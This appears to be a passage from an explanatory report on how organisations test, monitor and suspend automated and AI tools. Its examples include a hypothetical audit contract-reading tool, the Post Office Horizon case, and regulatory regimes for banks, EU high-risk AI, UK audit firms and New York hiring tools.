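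About 70 of the 1,750 contracts with missing annexes should contain a relevant clause, and the tool probably missed about 63 of them. With perhaps 24 ordinary misses elsewhere, the total is 87 of the quarter's 1,200 relevant contracts, or 7%. If the auditors find 60 of the 63, 27 misses remain, or a little over 2%. For each clause they find, somebody has to work out whether the client recorded revenue in the wrong period. The auditors should start with the clients whose accounts the firm has already signed off.

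Once the repaired tool has passed its retest, the firm can also run all 30,000 original files through it and read any contracts that it flags but the faulty version cleared. This takes little effort, but it won't find clauses that both versions miss.

The firm can do all of this only if it stored the original files, the text the model received, the version of each component, and the tool's dated answers. A firm that kept only the answers couldn't date the fault and might have to reread all 28,700 contracts. The firm may also have to re-examine contracts read before the last passed test. If the log had shown the update on 12 June, the June test would have missed an existing fault, and all contracts read since that update would be in doubt.

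### The Post Office Horizon case

Britain's Horizon system is an example of what can happen when an organisation learns of faults in a system but keeps using it and does not re-examine earlier decisions. Horizon was conventional accounting software, not AI. The Post Office introduced it in 1999 to keep the accounts of branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office itself often prosecuted the subpostmaster.

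Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that evidence to the public inquiry showed the Post Office knew of bugs in Horizon that subpostmasters could not see. It didn't disclose these bugs to the people it prosecuted. Between 2000 and 2015, it secured the convictions of more than 700 subpostmasters. In 2019, a court found that Horizon was unreliable. Other courts then began to overturn convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash the rest. In *Post Office scandal*, Lloyd puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000 and reports that compensation had passed £1.7 billion by the end of September 2026.

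A rule of evidence made these prosecutions easier. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer's output in a criminal case to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed it on the advice of the Law Commission for England and Wales, and the Post Office had argued for the change. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. In an assurance case, this would mean treating an unresolved claim as a supported one. The presumption also leaves it to the defendant, who usually has no access to the system, to refute the claim.

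The presumption wasn't the only cause. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court. The old rule, section 69, didn't fully protect defendants either. It was in force for most of the period from 1992 to 2000, when the Post Office used an earlier program called Capture in some branches. A 2024 report found that Capture was also likely to be faulty, and the first conviction linked to it has gone to the Court of Appeal. Still, section 69 would have required the Post Office to offer evidence that Horizon worked, which defendants could then have challenged.

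Reform has been slow. The ministry asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 but withdrew the amendment, according to *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. In March she proposed abolishing the presumption and admitting computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew that proposal too, after the minister indicated that she would address the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, said that this would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable" (Hansard).

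The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* show that it approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. The meeting agenda describes the draft rules as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, so they would not end the presumption. The committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October and does not cover computer evidence. The presumption was therefore still in place that month, 21 months after the call for evidence.

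### When suspension is expensive

One reason for the delay is the ministry's concern that making prosecutors prove that every device works could slow down cases. The committee also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of such a requirement. Baroness Kidron replied in the Lords that the law can hardly leave computer evidence unexamined if it is so pervasive (Hansard). Lord Arbuthnot pointed out that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts still function.

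Companies face a similar objection. If an auditor can read 40 contracts a day, replacing the contract tool takes 250 auditor-days a month, or about 12 full-time auditors. Whoever pays them has a reason to loosen the tolerance, postpone the test or choose easy contracts for it. Schmidt and colleagues describe the same conflict in laboratories. A false alarm costs the laboratory money for troubleshooting, downtime and repeat tests, while an undetected fault harms patients. A laboratory that counted only its own costs would set its limits so wide that no control ever failed.

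Before each test, the firm should therefore set the tolerance, the number of cases, the number of attempts and the response to a failure. It may later have good reason to change a tolerance, for example if it learns that most missed clauses have little effect on revenue. But someone who doesn't lose out when the tool is suspended should approve the change, and it should apply only to future tests. The owner shouldn't benefit from avoiding a test either, because under the authorisation rules permission to use the tool expires when the evidence for it expires.

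If good tools fail the test too often, the firm should test them on more contracts instead of loosening the tolerance, since a larger test can pass more good tools without passing more bad ones. Labelling the extra contracts costs money, but so does replacing a good tool for a month.

A working fallback also makes it easier to suspend the tool, and the firm can check that the fallback works by rehearsing it. Once a quarter, auditors could read one working day's contracts, about 480, without the tool and with some clauses planted in them. The rehearsal may show that each auditor reads only 25 contracts a day instead of 40, in which case a suspension would need about 19 people instead of 12. It may also show that auditors miss more than 5% of the planted clauses, which would put the fallback itself outside the tolerance. If the firm can't find enough people, it should give the tool a smaller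 share of its contracts or keep a second supplier's tool tested and ready.

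## What regulators require and what their inspections have found

The regulators and laws covered here call for organisations to check their systems and answer for the results, but all leave the people in charge to decide what error rate to tolerate and how many cases to test. They differ on how often to test and what to do when a supplier won't show how its model works. Some of the most detailed advice is voluntary.

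### Banks in the United States and India

Banks use statistical models to price loans, set credit limits and estimate losses, so their supervisors faced this problem early. From 2011, the main US document was a letter called SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

Under SR 26-2, a good monitoring plan may include regular assessments of a model's limitations, during development and afterwards, and a procedure for dealing with problems. Banks normally validate a model (check that it performs as expected) before they first use it. If they urgently need the model before then, they should pay more attention to its limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and consider restricting the model or monitoring it more closely. They should also validate models they buy, even if the code is secret, and keep checking whether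 those models are still accurate.

The three banking agencies that issued SR 26-2 say the guidance isn't enforceable and that they won't criticise a bank for departing from it. In a footnote, they add that they may still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. An examiner presumably can't fault a bank just for failing to list its models' limitations, but could act if that failure made its lending unsafe.

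SR 26-2 also leaves out generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, because both are new and changing quickly. A conventional model that predicts early mortgage repayments therefore falls under the guidance, but a bank that used the contract tool would have to rely on its general risk controls. From a tester's point of view, the contract tool needs the guidance more, because a supplier can replace a hosted language model overnight, while the mortgage model changes only when the bank retrains it. The three agencies may still fill this gap. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of them, the OCC, announced a plan to ask for information about banks' use of both kinds of AI.

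India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), included both kinds in the final guidance it issued on 3 December 2026. According to Business Standard (2026), lenders that use such models need human oversight, checks on the outputs, and measures to deal with outputs that vary. If a lender can't see inside a supplier's model, it may validate the model from the outside. Much like the audit firm's tests, it can compare the outputs with benchmarks set in advance, compare past predictions with what happened, and check that the outputs are stable and robust.

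Lenders remain accountable for models they buy, but the RBI calls its text "in the nature of Guidance" and sets no deadline for following it, according to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*. The RBI also dropped a rule from its June draft that would have required lenders to keep records for ten years. The guidance still prohibits models that harm consumers and calls for a way to override or shut down AI models, Mint reports. It is unclear how the RBI would enforce a prohibition issued as guidance.

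### Makers and users of high-risk AI in the European Union

The EU has chosen binding law, but most of the relevant duties have not yet taken effect. The EU AI Act's *Chapter IX* requires the maker of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written plan, and to use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such a system, which the Act calls deployers, to follow the instructions, provide competent human oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents.

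Two of these duties, monitoring and keeping logs, are weaker than they look. Deployers have to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, so what they watch for depends partly on what the maker wrote. The minimum six months of logs would be enough to check back to a test passed three months ago, but an organisation that tests once a year and keeps only that minimum could lose half the records it needs.

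The high-risk rules were originally to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the main requirements, including the deployers' duties, to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The maker's duty to monitor is in a different chapter, which kept the general start date of 2 August 2026. But this monitoring is meant to check compliance with the postponed requirements, so the duty will have little practical effect until they apply.

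One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. One standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, is finished and the rest are still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The Commission also no longer has to issue a binding template for monitoring plans. It must instead give makers guidance, with an optional template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the earlier deadline.

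A system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A private lender's credit-scoring system from 2026 could therefore stay outside the rules as long as nobody significantly redesigns it, even if the people applying for loans changed completely.

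The list of sensitive uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and some insurance pricing, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). It does not name reading contracts for an audit as one of these uses, so the rules probably wouldn't apply to the contract tool.

Medical devices that use AI come under the high-risk rules in August 2028. EU device law already makes manufacturers monitor their products after sale, and the Act lets them add the AI monitoring to their existing monitoring plan if that gives equivalent protection. Kopanitsa's four hospital systems lost calibration although nobody had modified them. Under the exemption for older systems, similar systems in private hospitals could remain outside the Act, though device law would still apply. In the United States, manufacturers can have some later changes cleared in advance through a predetermined change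 control plan.

### What inspectors found at UK audit firms

The binding rule for UK audit firms is a general requirement, in the quality management standard ISQM (UK) 1, to obtain, maintain and use appropriate technology. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) adds detail in documents such as *AI in audit* (2025), which describes what firms should record about AI tools, but it will assess firms only against the standards. If a firm can't get enough information from a supplier, it may rely on independent assurance that the tool works as intended. If the supplier keeps updating the tool without version numbers, the firm should document how it ensures the tool remains suitable.

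The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) looked at how the six largest firms approve and maintain automated audit tools. All six tested tools before release, but afterwards they mostly counted how many audit teams used the more popular ones, typically to manage licences. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. Only one had anything like a performance indicator, and it compared usage with a target. By that measure, the contract tool would look better as more teams adopted it, even if an update had raised its miss rate to 15%.

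Only two firms listed a tool's limitations on its approval form, while others put them in training material. The firms typically retested a tool only after a change, and they generally relied on its owner to notice when a change required retesting. Two firms asked owners to confirm every year that nothing significant had changed. One set a maximum of three years between certifications.

The evidence dates from 2024, so the firms may have improved since, and the FRC's 2026 guidance now lists reasons to certify a tool again. The review relied on the firms' answers, their documents and a small sample of tools. It did not measure how often the tools made mistakes, so it shows that the firms had no way to know whether their tools were getting worse, but not whether any were. It also provides little evidence about tools like the contract reader, because in 2024 the firms used generative AI only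 for chatbots and similar aids.

### What the Financial Conduct Authority found

In October 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services*. Some firms had started using AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions, and that arrangements added later left gaps in accountability. Some firms had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI. Others accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them, and one had to redesign a product after the model behind it was withdrawn.

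The FCA also described firms that did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). At the audit firm, this could mean checking the same 30 contracts every day even though a new client sends only scans.

How often these failings occur is unknown. Drawing on its supervision and its contacts with firms and others, the FCA published 20 short case studies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) describes them as illustrative. They show that the problems occur, but measuring how often would require inspecting a representative group of firms. The FCA proposes no new rules because it thinks firms' existing duties to customers, and their duty to control outsourced work, are sufficient.

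### New York City's yearly audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, forbids employers to screen candidates with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the group it selects most often. If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

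The employer has to publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.4 can comply with it, though other laws still prohibit discrimination. The audit doesn't test whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

Few employers seem to have published the bias audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires for automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. In practice, employers decide for themselves whether their tools do.

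In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on how the city enforced the law. The city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

### The requirements side by side

All of these regimes hold the organisation that uses a system responsible for at least part of what happens, and the EU gives the maker duties as well. On other points they differ:

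| Who must act | When to test again | Known limits | A supplier's model | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | Depends on the risk and on changes | Assess them over time | Validate and monitor it | No, though agencies may act on unsafe practices |
| Indian lenders | The lender's own policy decides | Manage hard-to-explain and varying outputs | Test its outputs if the inside is hidden | Issued as guidance, with no start date |
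| Makers and users of high-risk AI in the EU | Monitor throughout use, with no set test dates | Users follow the maker's instructions | Maker and user each have duties | Yes, mostly from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK audit firms | The firm decides | Record when the tool is suitable | Independent assurance may be enough | Only the general standards |
| New York City employers | Every year | Compare selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | It needs the same audit | Yes |

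The contract tool could miss 10% of the relevant clauses and still meet the requirements in any of the first four rows, if its owner had documented a reason to accept that rate.

### Fixed dates or risk-based timing

Bank supervisors have been moving away from fixed review intervals. Under SR 11-7, they asked banks to review each model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 lets the timing vary with the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. In India, a 2024 draft on credit models called for independent validation at least annually (Parikh and Varma, 2024, *RBI's new credit risk standards are game changer for Indian economy*). The 2026 guidance leaves the details to each lender.

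The argument for timing tests by risk is that testers' time is limited. Suppose a bank has 120 models, 20 of which could do serious damage, and has staff to do 120 validations a year. With the same amount of work, it can test every model once a year, or test the 20 every quarter and the other 100 every two and a half years. If each test catches any fault present, the second schedule cuts the average duration of a fault in the dangerous models from six months to six weeks, but raises it in the others from six months to fifteen.

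UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, has published an argument that quarterly sign-offs don't work for AI that learns continuously. That is a good reason to monitor between tests, but the tests may still be useful.

The argument for testing on fixed dates is that the tests happen even if nobody notices a change. Risk-based timing depends on someone recognising one, and the FRC found that firms generally left this to the tool's owner, who often can't see a supplier's update or a gradual shift in clients' contracts. An inspector can also easily see that the last test was fourteen months ago, whereas showing that a bank chose too long an interval means disputing the bank's own view of which models are dangerous.

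That view is open to manipulation, because a low rating saves the bank money. A common rating method would help. Mondaq describes one from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, that rates a system by how complex it is, whether a person would catch an error before it did harm, and how bad the harm could be. The contract tool does well on the second point for flagged contracts, because an auditor reads each one, but badly for cleared contracts, because nobody reads them. The RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), in its June draft, also warned lenders not to let a good result on one factor cancel out a bad one on another.

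The best schedule is probably one based on risk, with a maximum interval between tests. The draft came close to this by calling for validation before and after release, after modifications, in response to other triggers, and periodically. The maximum has to be short enough to keep faults from going undetected for long. If the contract tool develops a hidden fault once every 24 months on average, and only scheduled tests reveal it, the tool will be faulty about 6% of the time with quarterly tests, 21% with yearly tests, and 48% with tests every three years. A three-year limit may suit a stable program that adds up invoices, but it is far too long for a hosted language model.

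New York's experience suggests that a date set by law achieves little if employers can decide the law doesn't cover them and the enforcer rarely finds out.

### Owner, tester and outside reviewer

The RBI's June draft separates roles more sharply than the other documents. An *owner* makes sure that the model suits its purpose, a *validator* tests it, and internal auditors check that both are doing their work. The validator has to be independent of the model's development, ownership and use. Independence from use is easy to overlook. At the audit firm, it means that the partners whose teams would have to supply 250 auditor-days a month if the tool failed should not test it.

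The Federal Reserve puts less weight on the tester's position in the organisation. In its guidance, it asks for testers with enough expertise to challenge a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough influence to get the model changed, and it says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the work rather than on organisational structure. This suits a small firm that can't afford a separate department. But an outsider can verify a reporting line much more easily than a tester's objectivity, so a firm that relies on objectivity alone should keep the tester's working papers for others to examine.

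A supplier's own tests can't replace independent testing. The draft would have required lenders to validate the models they bought themselves, even if the supplier provided certificates. The FRC accepts independent assurance when a firm can't get the information. Like a SOC 2 report, this assurance may not cover the tool's miss rate on the firm's own contracts.

New York bars anyone from auditing a hiring tool if they helped to develop, distribute or use it, or if they have a financial interest in the employer or the supplier. The employer may still choose and pay the auditor. These rules protect the calculation from conflicts of interest, but they don't require the auditor to ask whether the ratio is the right measure.

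The outside reviewer's job is to check the testing. SR 26-2 says that internal auditors would generally evaluate whether the validation is rigorous rather than repeat it. Suppose the testers read 5,200 random contracts, found 208 with a relevant clause, and reported that the tool missed 2 of those, or 1%. If the testers had also overlooked 10 relevant contracts that the tool missed, the tool would actually have missed 12 of 218, or 5.5%, which exceeds the tolerance. A reviewer who reread 500 of the contracts that both the testers and the tool had cleared would find one of the 10 on average, and none about 35% of the time.

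The reviewer could learn more by planting clauses among the testers' contracts, as the firm already does with its junior staff.
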